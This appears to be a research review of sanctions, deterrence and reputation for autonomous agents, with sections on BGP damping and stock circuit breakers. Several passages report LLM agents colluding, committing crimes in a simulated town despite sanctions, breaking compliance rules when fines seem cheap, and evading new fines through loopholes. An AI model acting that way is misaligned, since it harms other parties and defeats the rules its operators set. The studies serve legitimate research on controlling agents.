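A program checks for signs of collusion: firms acting in parallel, rigid quantities, one firm dominating a product, and firms specialising more than competition would explain. It first issues a warning with no fine. If the signs continue, it fines the firm 35%, then 75%, then 100% of its profit for the round, with a minimum fine of 200, and finally suspends it for, say, five rounds. A firm that stays clean for two rounds earns a credit that lowers its fine by one level.

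At a profit of 1,800, the first fine is 630. It outweighs the gain of 356 if the regulator catches a colluding firm in at least 56% of rounds. The highest fine outweighs the gain at a detection rate of only about 20%, so escalation matters most if the regulator often misses collusion.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues compared the regulator with two alternatives, no rule and a written ban on collusion in the firms' prompts. They ran each version 90 times, using three models and the three possible pairings between them. They scored collusion from 0 to 4, based on how far specialisation and concentration exceeded the competitive level.

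| Version | Average collusion score | Runs with severe collusion | Firms' combined profit per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 3.10 | 50% | 79,829 |
| Written ban | 3.02 | 44% | 76,711 |
| Regulator | 1.82 | 6% | 66,815 |

The regulator lowered the average score for all six combinations of models. It issued 303 warnings and 427 fines, and acted in 81 of the 90 runs, unlike some graduated schemes whose penalties never take effect in simulation. It suspended firms only 12 times, because the program blocked another 244 suspensions where the signs of collusion had not lasted long enough.

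It is less clear that the fines caused the improvement. In every round, the regulator also told each firm its status and advised it to diversify across products to recover its standing. The written ban also prohibited specialising, but it gave firms no such feedback. As with the notes to merchants in Yang and colleagues' experiments, there was no test of the messages without the fines.

The collusion score also measures the same things the regulator penalises, so a firm could improve its score by making more of its weaker product while keeping total output low and prices high. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues acknowledge that firms might learn to game the fixed thresholds. The prices customers pay would be a better test.

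The profit figures suggest that collusion may not have been very tempting. Two competing firms would together earn about 2,889 per round, so they would need just under 28 rounds to make the 79,829 that the firms without a regulator earned. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues set out to replicate an experiment that lasted 50 rounds. If their own runs lasted at least 28, the firms without a regulator earned less than competing firms would have. In that case, the fines had little or no gain to outweigh, and firms that do profit from collusion might be much harder to deter.

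## Sanctions that did not change the offender

The regulator in Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues' study sent firms advice along with fines, so it is unclear how much the fines achieved on their own. In *Guardrails Between Agents*, Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin (2026) tested sanctions in a simulated town where agents could punch, intimidate and rob each other. In the main comparison, the town had more crime with sanctions than without them, mostly because one agent ignored them. Software that blocked the harmful actions stopped all crime.

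### A violent town and its copy

The town is a copy of an earlier one from *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), which ran ten language-model agents there for 15 days. The agents worked, voted and wrote their own laws. The rules banned violence, theft and arson, and agents could file complaints at a police station, but nobody acted on them.

Akkil and colleagues ran the town with several models. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.6 committed no crimes. *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society* (Angelo, 2026) reports that with Grok 4.1 Fast, there were 183 crimes and all ten agents were dead within four days. Hyland-Wood and colleagues concluded from the logs that these agents died when they ran out of energy, which they had to keep recharging, so the violence does not seem to have killed them.

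The original code was not public, so Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town from its published prompts and logs and called it CoordX World. It has ten agents and 39 tools, and each agent takes one turn per simulated hour. The researchers chose Grok as the hardest case and ran all the agents on a newer Grok model because the original model was no longer available.

The researchers also rewarded crime. Punching or intimidating someone earned 80 points of Influence, which raised an agent's pay from work, and a thief could take up to 40 credits. The researchers chose the lowest reward that produced at least ten crimes a day in trial runs without enforcement. The overall amount of crime is therefore a product of the design, and only the differences between rules are informative. The studies count crimes and do not measure the agents' welfare.

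### Sanctions and refusal compared

The second of their four studies compared four rules, with five runs of three simulated days for each:

- **No enforcement.** Agents could report crimes, but nothing happened to the offender.
- **Uncertain proof.** A victim or witness could report a crime, and the program then decided at random whether the report was proven. The odds matched the share of such crimes that police in New South Wales clear up, such as 49% for intimidation and 21% for theft. A proven report brought an immediate sanction.
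- **Certain proof.** The program recorded every action with a digital signature, so it could prove any report of a crime that had really happened.
- **Refusal.** The program rejected any attempt to use one of the four crime tools.

| Rule | Crimes | By the worst offender | By the other nine agents | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 152 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Uncertain proof | 267 | 249 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
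| Certain proof | 260 | 251 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Agents had to walk to the police station to file a report, and few did. Only about 6% of crimes led to a sanction when proof was uncertain, and 4% when it was certain, so the study was a weak test of punishment.

The increase in crime may be due to chance, because the number of crimes varied widely between runs with the same rules. When proof was certain, it ranged from 2 to 123 per run.

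The worst offender, an agent called Anchor, committed all of the additional crimes. The other nine agents committed fewer crimes under both kinds of punishment. Most of them cannot have been sanctioned, since certain proof led to only 11 sanctions across five runs. If the drop is real, their prompts probably deterred them by describing the enforcement rule.

Recording actions does not seem to reduce crime by itself. In the first study, runs with every action signed but nothing enforced averaged 8.7 crimes, compared with 12.3 in runs without signatures, but three runs per condition are too few to draw much from that difference.

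### Reports from anywhere

The third study let agents file reports from any location. It compared only the two kinds of punishment, with five runs of two days each.

| Proof | Crimes | By Anchor | By the other nine agents | Reports | Share of reports proven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain | 154 | 126 | 28 | 50 | 42% |
| Certain | 118 | 107 | 11 | 39 | 92% |

Agents now filed about one report for every three crimes. The 8% of reports that failed when proof was certain did not match any crime. Making proof certain was followed by fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs.

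Hyland-Wood and colleagues attribute the reduction in crimes to the other nine agents rather than Anchor. But Anchor committed 19 fewer crimes with certain proof, more than half of the total reduction of 36. Crimes per run ranged from 5 to 43 even with certain proof, so five runs are too few to show which agents responded, or whether any did.

They also conclude that deterrence reduced crime, but the third study had no runs without enforcement. The town without enforcement in the second study averaged 12.7 crimes a day, while the averages in the third study were 15.4 with uncertain proof and 11.8 with certain proof. This comparison is rough because the studies had different lengths, but it gives little reason to think either kind of punishment reduced crime overall.

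The comparison is harder to interpret because the prompts also differed. Agents in the certain-proof condition read that a reported crime "is always proven", while the others read that it might be. Any effect could have come from this wording, the sanctions, or both. This matters less for an operator who intends to announce the rule anyway.

### Why crime still paid

Hyland-Wood and colleagues estimated whether an agent that weighed costs against gains would have had reason to stop. An act of intimidation gained the offender 80, and a proven report cost it 210. If agents report a third of crimes and the program proves every report, the expected cost is

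0.33 × 210 = 69

With uncertain proof, the program proves 48.6% of intimidation reports, so the expected cost falls to

0.33 × 0.486 × 210 = 34

Both expected costs are below the gain of 80, so committing a crime was still profitable on average. For the expected cost to equal the gain, the penalty would have to be 80 divided by the chance that a crime is sanctioned. The table also shows this calculation for the second study, using the number of sanctions the program actually imposed and treating every crime as intimidation, which most were.

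| Where agents could report | Proof | Chance of a sanction | Expected cost | Penalty needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police station | Uncertain | 6% | 13 | 1,260 |
| Police station | Certain | 4% | 9 | 1,890 |
| Anywhere | Uncertain | 16% | 34 | 500 |
| Anywhere | Certain | 33% | 69 | 240 |

In the third study, the actual numbers of sanctions (21 and 36) suggest slightly higher penalties of about 590 and 260.

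When proof is certain, a modest increase in reporting would also have been enough to ensure that agents no longer gained from crime. At a penalty of 210, they would have to report 38% of crimes, compared with 78% when proof is uncertain.

The calculation treats certainty and severity as interchangeable, but research on people suggests that the certainty of being caught deters more than the severity of the punishment. The CoordX studies varied only certainty, so they cannot show whether the same is true of language models.

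Severe penalties also appear to have fewer drawbacks in this town than they would in a real market. The program counted a report as proven only if the crime had happened, so in the second and third studies larger penalties carried none of the usual risk from false positives.

Reporting was also risky. Under uncertain proof, offenders in the second study committed 28 crimes against agents who had successfully reported them. Under certain proof, they committed 33, including 25 in a single run. In the third study, there were 15 and 17 crimes against reporters. Hyland-Wood and colleagues interpret these as retaliation, although Anchor attacked so often that some of its victims would have been reporters by chance. If agents expect to be attacked after reporting, fewer will report, and deterring crime will require a larger penalty.

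Instead of waiting for reports, an operator with a complete record of actions could search it for crimes and sanction every one. This would raise the expected penalty in this town to 210. But software that can recognise every crime in a record can often recognise a crime early enough to refuse the action.

### An offender that ignored the penalty

A larger penalty would probably not have stopped Anchor, which committed 86% of the crimes in the third study and received 54 of the 57 sanctions. Its profile, copied from Emergence World, includes an instruction to "manufacture productive conflict" and lists physical confrontations among its methods. In its stated reasoning, Anchor treated a report as more of the conflict it had been instructed to create.

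Of the 57 sanctions, 49 were followed by another crime from the same agent. Half of these crimes came within one simulated hour of the sanction, or about one turn. Seven of the other eight sanctions came in the last two hours of a run, when the agent had almost no time left to reoffend.

These figures do not rule out a small effect. Anchor averaged about one crime every two hours, so its next crime would usually have come quickly even if sanctions had slowed it a little. Comparing its crime rate before and after each sanction would be a better test.

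Some evidence also suggests that Anchor was not committing crimes for the reward. Hyland-Wood and colleagues turned off the effects of Influence in six extra pairs of runs, and crime fell in three pairs and rose in three. If removing the benefit of a crime makes no clear difference, the expected-cost calculation probably does not describe the offender, and a penalty based on it would not work.

The profile alone does not explain Anchor's behaviour either. In Emergence World's Claude town, an agent with the same profile committed no crimes and proposed a law requiring public research claims to be testable, arguably a more productive kind of conflict. In a town with several models, Anchor ran on Gemini 3 Flash and committed only 3 of the 237 crimes, while two other agents using the same model committed 216.

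Akkil and colleagues also report that Grok agents broke the rules in 0.4% of their actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% in the all-Grok town. They attribute this to the influence of better-behaved neighbours. However, Grok did not play Anchor in the mixed town, so some of the difference may come from the profiles it was given. An operator may reduce the violations of an agent like Anchor more by having its owner change its instructions or model than by increasing its fines.

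The CoordX results are therefore mostly about one combination of model and profile. They show that a sanction can fail completely against an agent with that combination, but not how often operators will encounter one. Punishment could work better where many agents each commit a few crimes for gain.

### When the threat of punishment lowers crime

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Law in Silico*, found that the severity of punishment strongly affected what language models predicted people would do. They gave the models 10,000 profiles of people, with details such as age, income and drug use, and asked what each person would do in a tempting situation. In one situation, the person sees an expensive handbag in a shop window and can borrow money, steal the bag or walk away. The prompt gave one of six levels of likely punishment, from no legal consequences to more than seven years in prison.

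With Qwen2.5-72B, crime rose sharply when the prompt described no consequences and fell as the punishment became more severe. At the fourth level of severity, theft carried one to two years in prison. At that level and above, nobody in the simulation of one developed country committed any of the three crimes tested.

The prompt instructed the model to simulate a person's decision and answer with one letter. The model gained nothing from a theft and lost nothing if the person went to prison. The experiment therefore shows that the model predicts punishment will deter people, but not whether a penalty would deter the model itself when it acts as an agent.

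A second experiment by Wang and colleagues is closer to CoordX World. A language model played a company whose goal was profit, and three others played its workers. When new laws raised the fines for one way of exploiting the workers, the company switched to other ways that the law did not yet cover. Unlike Anchor, it responded to penalties, but partly by evading them. This suggests that the effect of a fine depends on whether it interferes with the goal in the agent's instructions. This could be tested directly in CoordX World by telling Anchor to maximise Influence and then raising the penalty.

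A penalty that is too small can also do harm by seeming like a price for breaking the rule. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend suppliers to a company. A regulation required certified suppliers, and the cheapest of these cost $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. When the prompt added that audits were unlikely and the fine was $2,400, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and to 48% for Gemma 4 31B.

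Okamoto and colleagues write that penalty information substantially reduced compliance in all the models they tested, but their results for this comparison show a fall in seven of the twelve, sometimes of only a few percentage points. Grok 4.1 Fast, the model that produced the violent town in Emergence World, complied every time with or without the fine, so it can follow a clear rule in another setting. The researchers also raised the fine and the chance of an audit together, so their results cannot separate the effect of a larger fine from that of a more likely audit.

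Letting agents punish each other lowered contributions in Teo's games, and Bin Tareaf found the same in four of the nine models where the comparison was possible. Two models never paid to punish anyone, and their contributions did not change.

### Refusing the action

Refusal does not depend on how an agent responds to penalties. In the second study, the program blocked 37 attempted crimes, 36 of them by Anchor. No crimes occurred because of this design, and any software that disabled the four crime tools would have achieved the same result.

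Blocking a harmful action works only if the program can detect it before it happens. This was easy in CoordX World because each crime had its own tool with no legitimate use. A program cannot as easily distinguish an honest message from a misleading one, and agents could still deceive or insult each other through the permitted tools. Hyland-Wood and colleagues did not measure those harms, or what honest agents might lose if a block covered actions with legitimate uses.

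For such actions, an operator could set a quota. In the first study, some runs allowed a fixed number of each type of crime, based on Australian crime rates. Agents never exceeded these limits, but in one run they used up the allowance for intimidation and switched to punching. An operator therefore has to limit close substitutes together.

The party that runs the program also has to be honest. The fourth study divided the agents among three organisations, one of which hosted the town. All crime tools were supposed to be blocked. In five runs with an honest host, there were no crimes. In five other runs, the researchers made the host exempt its own agents, delete their crimes from the log and file false reports against others. Anchor, which belonged to the host, committed 71 crimes. The host rejected all 42 complaints about these crimes and upheld all 55 of its own false reports, each of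 which led to a sanction on an innocent agent.

The other organisations' agents filed 3 complaints on the first day and 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. By contrast, the workers in Wang and colleagues' simulation filed about half as many lawsuits when the legal system was corrupt.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues' solution is a shared record in which an action takes effect only if every other organisation's software approves it. With this record, the same cheating produced no crimes and no false convictions in five runs. Two of the authors designed the protocol behind the record, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their hypotheses in advance and published every run, but they chose which attacks to test. The cheating organisation always approved its rivals' legitimate actions, whereas a real competitor could block honest agents by refusing approval.

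## Agents that can start again under a new name

In CoordX World, Anchor kept the same name however many sanctions it received. In an open market, an owner can abandon a name with a bad reputation, so a reputation penalty never hurts the owner more than replacing the name would. Making new names expensive deters cheats, but honest newcomers have to pay too.

### Why newcomers pay

In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) modeled a large population whose members meet at random to play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1. Some players leave each period, and the same number of newcomers arrive. Everyone can look up the history of any name. Players occasionally make mistakes.

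If nobody can change names, players can cooperate with everyone except those who broke this rule in the previous period. Nearly everyone then cooperates nearly all the time. This fails once players can change names freely, because a player can defect, gain 1, and return as a newcomer, and everyone cooperates with newcomers.

The alternative is a system of dues, in which a newcomer always cooperates but established players sometimes defect against it. Each defection lowers the newcomer's payoff by 2 and raises the established player's by 1. If players stay for ten periods on average, established players have to defect in about 58% of their meetings with newcomers. A newcomer's average payoff in its first period is then slightly below zero, which is just low enough to stop established players from cheating and starting again.

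Dues waste value because the newcomer loses more than the other player gains. In this example, the waste is about 0.53 per player over a lifetime worth 10, or 5%. Each player causes that loss only once, so if players stayed for 100 periods, it would be 0.5%. A market where owners constantly create and retire agents would lose much more.

Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better than requiring dues from newcomers when the population is large and mistakes are rare. Distrusting newcomers only after a period in which someone misbehaved, for example, would help little, because in a large population somebody makes a mistake almost every period and newcomers would nearly always be under suspicion. Starting newcomers on low-stakes deals is less efficient than dues, because established players gain nothing from it.

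An entry fee wastes no money, since the operator can pass it on, but it can keep poorer players out. In one of the paper's examples, each unit of money matters a hundredth as much to wealthy players as to poor ones. A fee has to be over 100 to outweigh a wealthy player's gain of 1 from cheating, but poor players can expect to earn at most 10 in a lifetime, so they would never join.

Friedman and Resnick also propose a certificate that each person can obtain only once per market. A cryptographic technique lets the issuer check who is applying without learning which name the certificate belongs to. Players distrust anyone without a certificate, and newcomers who have one need not accept poor treatment at first. For software agents, the issuer would have to certify owners, and an owner with several companies might obtain several certificates.

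### The most a reputation penalty can cost

Suppose that in the spreadsheet market a new registration costs 1 credit, and buyers pay a newcomer 8 credits instead of 10 for each of its first seven jobs. Starting again then costs an owner 15 credits. The operator inspects one job in four and always recognises cheating in the jobs it inspects.

| Future profit lost by keeping the old name | Owner's cheapest response | Owner's loss | Expected cost of cheating once |
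|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Keep the name | 10 | 2.50 |
| 15 | Either | 15 | 3.75 |
| 30 | Start again | 15 | 3.75 |
| 100 | Start again | 15 | 3.75 |

Cheating gains the seller 6 credits, so no reputation penalty, however severe, will deter it. To deter it, the operator could inspect more than 40% of jobs, or the market could raise the cost of starting again above 24 credits. Buyers would raise that cost by demanding the discount on twelve jobs instead of seven, but every honest newcomer would then give up 24 credits, the profit on six ordinary jobs.

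### When a good reputation makes cheating more tempting

The gain from cheating is fixed in that example, but customers entrust more to an agent with a good reputation. *Tempting the Agent*, by Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, models this using the agent's reputation level *F* and the depth of its record *M*, both between 0 and 1. Both raise demand *v*, the value of the business customers entrust to the agent. In the numerical examples, *v* = √(*F* × *M*), so an agent with a perfect reputation level but a thin record (*M* = 0.01) attracts only a tenth of the maximum demand.

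Each period the agent chooses between honest service and a one-off theft. Honest service earns a fee *f* per unit of demand, minus the cost of effort, and good work gradually improves the agent's reputation. If the agent steals, it takes a share θ of the value entrusted to it, pays a restart cost *R*, and begins again with a low *F* and *M*. With a discount factor *d*, theft pays if

θ × *v* − *R* + *d* × *V*(restart) > *f* × *v* − effort cost + *d* × *V*(next period)

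where *V* is the value of all future profit from a given position. A better reputation raises both sides, because the agent has more to steal now and more future business to lose.

The comparison is simplest in the limiting case where reputations never change. An honest agent then has no reason to spend anything on effort, and its fees are worth *f* × *v* / (1 − *d*) in total. The table uses the paper's standard settings, in which θ is 0.7, *f* is 0.06, *R* is 0.05, and *F* and *M* are both 0.01 for a restarted agent.

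| Demand | Theft, *d* = 0.90 | Honesty, *d* = 0.90 | Theft, *d* = 0.95 | Honesty, *d* = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.120 | 0.101 | 0.240 |
| 0.5 | 0.305 | 0.300 | 0.311 | 0.600 |
| 1.0 | 0.655 | 0.600 | 0.661 | 1.200 |

With *d* at 0.90, the agent is honest while its demand is below about 0.45 and steals above that level. With *d* at 0.95, it never steals, and a better reputation gives it more reason to be honest. The behavior changes at a *d* of about 0.914, where a lifetime of fees is worth as much as the share it could steal. Gatta and colleagues note that *d* is closer to 1 when customers arrive more often, so an agent with frequent business is easier to deter.

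The restart cost matters most for impatient agents. When *d* is 0.90, doubling the restart cost from 0.05 to 0.10 raises the demand at which theft becomes profitable from 0.45 to 0.95. At a restart cost of 0.11, theft is never profitable.

These figures overstate how effective reputation would be in practice, because a restarted agent in the limiting case can never rebuild its record. If the score has a retention factor of 0.9, an agent that restarts at 0.01 and gets perfect feedback reaches 0.5 after 7 jobs. With a retention factor of 0.99, it needs 68. Gatta and colleagues found that the limiting case closely matched their full solution when each new rating had a weight of 0.001, but became less accurate as the weight rose to 0.2. A better reputation then made theft more tempting in some positions and less tempting in others.

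They also compared an agent that has to restart with one that keeps its name and receives a rating of zero. At a retention factor of 0.9, stealing everything it can would lower the score of the agent that keeps its name only from 1 to 0.9. Theft was generally the best choice in fewer positions when the agent had to restart. An operator should therefore not treat a theft as another bad rating. But the model fixes in advance whether the agent restarts or keeps its name, while in an open market the owner can choose whichever leaves them better off.

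The number of positions in which theft is profitable does not predict how often agents will steal, because they may never reach some of those positions. With the standard settings, no agent would keep a perfect score for long, because the work needed to keep it costs 0.125 per period and fees bring in at most 0.06.

### Deposits that an agent can forfeit

An agent cannot recover a deposit that the operator already holds by abandoning its name. In the spreadsheet market, a deposit of 10 credits would raise the owner's loss from 15 to 25 and the expected cost of cheating to 6.25, just enough to deter it. Honest newcomers would get the 10 credits back when they left, whereas they never recover a discount. As Friedman and Resnick point out, the drawback is that a central authority has to decide when an agent has misbehaved.

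In *Tempting the Agent*, the deposit is a share *k* of demand. Theft now brings in only (θ − *k*) × *v*, but an honest agent loses *a* × *k* × *v* each period because it can't use the money for anything else. If *a* is 0.025 and *d* is 0.90, a deposit of just over 7% of demand is enough to prevent theft at every reputation level in the limiting case. For an agent that cares only about the current period, the deposit would have to be

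*k* = (θ − *f* − *R*) / (1 − *a*)

or about 61% of demand. Gatta and colleagues suggest this formula as one way to set the deposit. It is safe but expensive, since tying up that much money would cost an honest agent a quarter of its fees, compared with 3% for the smaller deposit. The model also has no false positives. If honest agents forfeited their deposits by mistake in 1% of periods, the larger deposit would cost them another tenth of their fees.

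A larger deposit can also lower the quality of honest work. The deposit grows with demand, so each additional customer is less profitable and the agent has less reason to attract customers with good work. Gatta and colleagues proved that, if the agent always stays honest, its most profitable level of effort never rises with the deposit. They recommend the smallest deposit that prevents theft.

A larger deposit can make theft more tempting for a busy agent. If *a* is greater than 1 − *d*, keeping the money tied up indefinitely costs the agent more than forfeiting it once. In the limiting case, this is never enough to make an honest agent steal, but only because the paper assumes that fees always exceed the cost of the deposit. An operator can reduce that cost by paying interest on deposits.

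### The ERC-8004 registries

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposed a standard for public lists of AI agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains. The standard has three registries, for identities, feedback and independent checks of agents' work. Anyone can register an agent. Each identity is a token that the owner can sell, so a buyer can acquire a good record without having earned it.

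The identity registry opened on Ethereum on 29 January 2026. By 1 September, it had 530,266 registrations from 321,100 addresses on 16 blockchains, according to *Web3 × AI Agents* (Shen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). BNB Chain, which had the most registrations, averaged only 1.2 per address, while 54 addresses on Avalanche averaged 33.5 each. A limit on registrations per address would therefore not affect most registrations, and owners could avoid it by creating more addresses.

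There are far fewer working agents than registrations. Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, examined all 173,473 registrations on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. Only about 12,000 had a valid description file that listed a service (3% of registrations on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base). The first 10,000 registrations on Ethereum took less than eight hours and belonged to 394 wallets. Liu (2026), in *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum*, could retrieve a readable description for only 72 of these 10,000 registrations.

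The feedback registry does little to make a new name expensive. It stops owners from rating their own agents, but they can do so from another wallet. Reviewers need not have bought anything, and at least 98.7% of the feedback on each blockchain came without proof of payment or a link to a task. Xiong and colleagues put the median cost of a review at 5.5 cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on the other two blockchains. After a theft, an owner can register a new agent and give it a perfect average with a single fake review. If buyers rely on that average, restarting costs little more than the registration fee.

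A rival can ruin an honest agent's average just as easily, because the software puts almost no limit on how high or low a rating can be. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would reduce that average to zero.

Much of the existing feedback may be fake. Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose wallets were first funded by the same source. These made up 59–91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. Without their feedback, 16% of rated agents on Ethereum, 78% on BNB Smart Chain and 87% on Base would have no ratings. A shared source of funds does not prove that reviewers are working together, so some of those flagged may be independent.

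Xiong and colleagues recommend requiring proof of a transaction with each review, replacing the average with a median, and making reviewers put down a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their review. Shen and colleagues suggest deposits for registering agents. The standard's third registry could record checks by validators who have put down deposits, but Xiong and colleagues found no working version of it on the three main networks.

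A flat registration deposit would have the same problem as an entry fee. The median agent in Xiong and colleagues' payment data for Base had received only 70 cents, so a $1 deposit would exceed its total earnings, yet it would not deter an agent entrusted with thousands of dollars. A deposit that grows with the business an agent handles, as in *Tempting the Agent*, avoids this problem, but the operator must be able to measure that business. Xiong and colleagues often could not tell which agent a payment was for, because several agents shared a wallet or the money passed through a common escrow account.

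## Thresholds set too strictly: internet routing and Chinese share trading

The ERC-8004 registries impose hardly any sanctions, whereas sanctions in two older systems of independent agents were triggered too easily. Internet routers ignored working routes for up to an hour after one brief failure, and a Chinese rule meant to calm the stock market closed it early on two of the rule's first four days.

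### How routers score an unstable route

The internet consists of separately run networks. Their routers use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce to neighbouring networks which blocks of addresses, called prefixes, they can reach and by what path. If a link keeps failing and recovering, its router keeps withdrawing and re-announcing the route, and routers across the internet have to process each change. According to *RIPE Routing Working Group Recommendations On Route-flap Damping* (Smith and Panigl, 2006), this load sometimes crashed routers in the early 1990s.

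Engineers responded in 1993 with route flap damping, which makes a router ignore routes that change too often. It combines a decaying score with a circuit breaker. A router keeps a penalty score for every route it hears from each neighbour. With the default settings of Cisco, a large router manufacturer, it adds 1,000 points when the neighbour withdraws the route and 500 when the neighbour switches to a different path. The score halves every 15 minutes, which is a retention factor of about 0.955 per minute. Once the score passes 2,000, the router ignores the route until the score drops below 750. A route with a score of *P* that causes no more trouble is therefore out of use for

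15 × log₂(*P* / 750) minutes

A score of 3,000 points has to halve twice to fall to 750, which takes 30 minutes, while a score of 2,000 takes about 21 minutes. The default settings also limit any suspension to an hour, the time a score of 12,000 takes to fall to 750.

*BGP Route Flap Damping* (Villamizar, 1998), the standard for this rule, set the goal of reducing router load without delaying the recovery of generally well-behaved routes.

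### One failure that looked like several

Mao, Govindan and colleagues (2002), in *Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence*, showed that damping could fall far short of this goal. In their main example, five networks all connect to each other, and only network 1 has a direct link to a destination. An outside network, X, can reach that destination only through network 5.

When network 1 loses its link, it withdraws the route. Network 5 then tries a path through network 2 and two longer paths, reporting each one to X. When it finds that all three depended on the broken link, it withdraws the route. X adds 500 points for each new path and 1,000 for the withdrawal, for a total of just under 2,500. If network 1 repairs the link a minute later, X still ignores the route for about 25 minutes, although the link failed only once.

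Routers from Juniper, another manufacturer, had a higher limit of 3,000. But they also added 1,000 points when a route came back, so the same failure scored about 3,500 and still triggered a suspension.

In simulations of fully connected networks, larger groups had longer delays, up to the one-hour maximum. Without damping, the route was usable again within 30 seconds. Mao and colleagues also simulated a small part of the real internet, where one failure led to a suspension in 11 of 50 runs. Halving the points for a path change prevented all 11 suspensions. In 200 runs on an artificial layout of six networks, the same adjustment only reduced suspensions from 53 to 35. The right number of points therefore depended on the connections between distant networks, which a router's operator could not control.

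Damping could also penalise a network for having many backup connections, because these give other routers more paths to try after a failure. In simulations, Pei, Massey and Zhang found that damping worked as intended only when a route kept failing.

A router searching for a replacement moves steadily from better paths to worse ones, whereas an unstable route goes back and forth. Mao and colleagues therefore proposed a version of damping that adds points only when the direction changes. In their simulations, it eliminated the mistaken suspensions and needed at most eight extra messages to catch an unstable route.

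By 2006, neither internet providers nor router manufacturers had taken up the idea. Smith and Panigl therefore advised providers not to use damping at all, in a document for RIPE, a forum of European network operators. They reported a case in which one withdrawal produced 41 routing events a few networks away, and concluded that "the cure has become worse than the disease". Routers had also become much faster, so unstable routes did less harm than in 1993, and even a perfectly accurate score would have justified fewer suspensions than before.

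### Raising the limit

In 2011, Pelsser, Maennel and colleagues tested whether a higher limit could make damping worthwhile again (*Route Flap Damping Made Usable*). They modified a Cisco router to calculate penalty scores from live routing messages for a week without ignoring any routes. In that week, 3% of prefixes accounted for 36% of the messages.

The table shows estimates of what each limit would have done, from the internet standard *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (RFC 7196; Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014).

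| Limit | Prefixes suspended | Share of all prefixes | Reduction in update messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 43,342 | 13.2% | 47% |
| 4,000 | 11,253 | 3.4% | 26% |
| 6,000 | 4,352 | 1.3% | 19% |
| 12,000 | 720 | 0.2% | 11% |
| 20,000 | 261 | 0.1% | 7% |

Raising the limit from 2,000 to 12,000 would have spared 42,622 prefixes from suspension, but the reduction in messages would have been 36 percentage points smaller. On average, suspending one of the 720 worst prefixes saved at least 19 times as many messages as suspending one of the others.

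Pelsser and colleagues did not measure how many of the suspensions would have been false positives, because a router cannot detect what caused a change. They inferred that many would have been, since 68% of the prefixes whose scores passed 2,000 spent no more than an hour above it during the week. The estimates come from one router and leave out any effect of damping on other routers, although scores had a similar distribution when they added routing data recorded elsewhere.

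RFC 7196 recommends a limit of at least 6,000, or 12,000 for cautious operators. If a route fails at regular intervals and each failure adds 1,000 points, its score passes 2,000 only if it fails more than once every 15 minutes. It has to fail about every four minutes to pass 6,000, and more than once every two minutes to pass 12,000. A single failure can still push the score past either limit if it causes enough path changes. If the 41 events that Smith and Panigl described were 40 path changes and a withdrawal, all reported by one neighbour in quick succession, the score would be about 21,000.

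The higher limit also makes each suspension longer. A route whose penalty has just reached 12,000 needs an hour to get back to 750, the level at which routers accept it again. An operator who found this excessive could raise that level too. At 3,000, the wait would be 30 minutes.

Two other settings could keep the new limits from taking effect. Existing software capped scores at about 12,000, so a higher limit would never have triggered, and RFC 7196 told manufacturers to raise the cap to at least 50,000. But it told them to keep their default limits, to avoid disrupting networks that relied on them. An operator who turned damping on without changing the settings would therefore still get a limit of 2,000, which the document calls overly aggressive.

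### China's two-step trading halt

After steep falls in share prices in 2015, China introduced a stock market circuit breaker in January 2016. It stopped trading across the whole market, unlike SWARM's circuit breaker, which suspends single agents. Trading paused for 15 minutes if the CSI 300, an index of 300 major stocks, fell 5% below its previous close. If it fell 7%, the market closed for the day.

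*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and Wang, 2017) reports that on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index took over two hours of trading to fall 5%. After the pause, the fall reached 7% within seven minutes. On 7 January the index passed both thresholds again, and the session lasted only 30 minutes, including a 15-minute pause. The authorities suspended the rule the same day.

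Something similar had happened in the United States on 27 October 1997. The Dow Jones index fell by 350 points, or 4.5%, which triggered a 30-minute halt. Twenty-four minutes after trading resumed, the index reached the second limit of 550 points, roughly 7%, and the market closed early. Regulators then widened the thresholds considerably. China's thresholds in 2016 were close to the ones the United States had abandoned.

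### Why a nearby halt makes traders sell

Chen and colleagues' model has two groups of investors who disagree about how fast a company's dividend will grow. The optimists borrow money to buy extra shares. This is reasonable while the market is open, because they can sell some if bad news arrives. Once it closes, they can't sell, and a large enough fall in the shares' value could leave them unable to repay their loans. They therefore stop borrowing by the time the market closes, and the price has to fall until the pessimists are willing to hold the shares.

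Without a halt, the price is an average of the two groups' valuations, weighted by their wealth. Suppose optimists value a share at 100, pessimists value it at 90, and optimists have 90% of the wealth. The share trades at 99, but if a halt is about to close the market, the price drops to 90. If the two groups were equally wealthy, it would drop only from 95 to 90. A halt can therefore lower the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth.

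Optimists begin to sell as the price approaches the threshold, which pushes the price closer and gives them reason to sell more. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model, it is negligible when the price is far from the threshold and generally grows as the price gets closer. The investors in the model sell because being unable to trade is a real risk for anyone who has borrowed, not because they panic.

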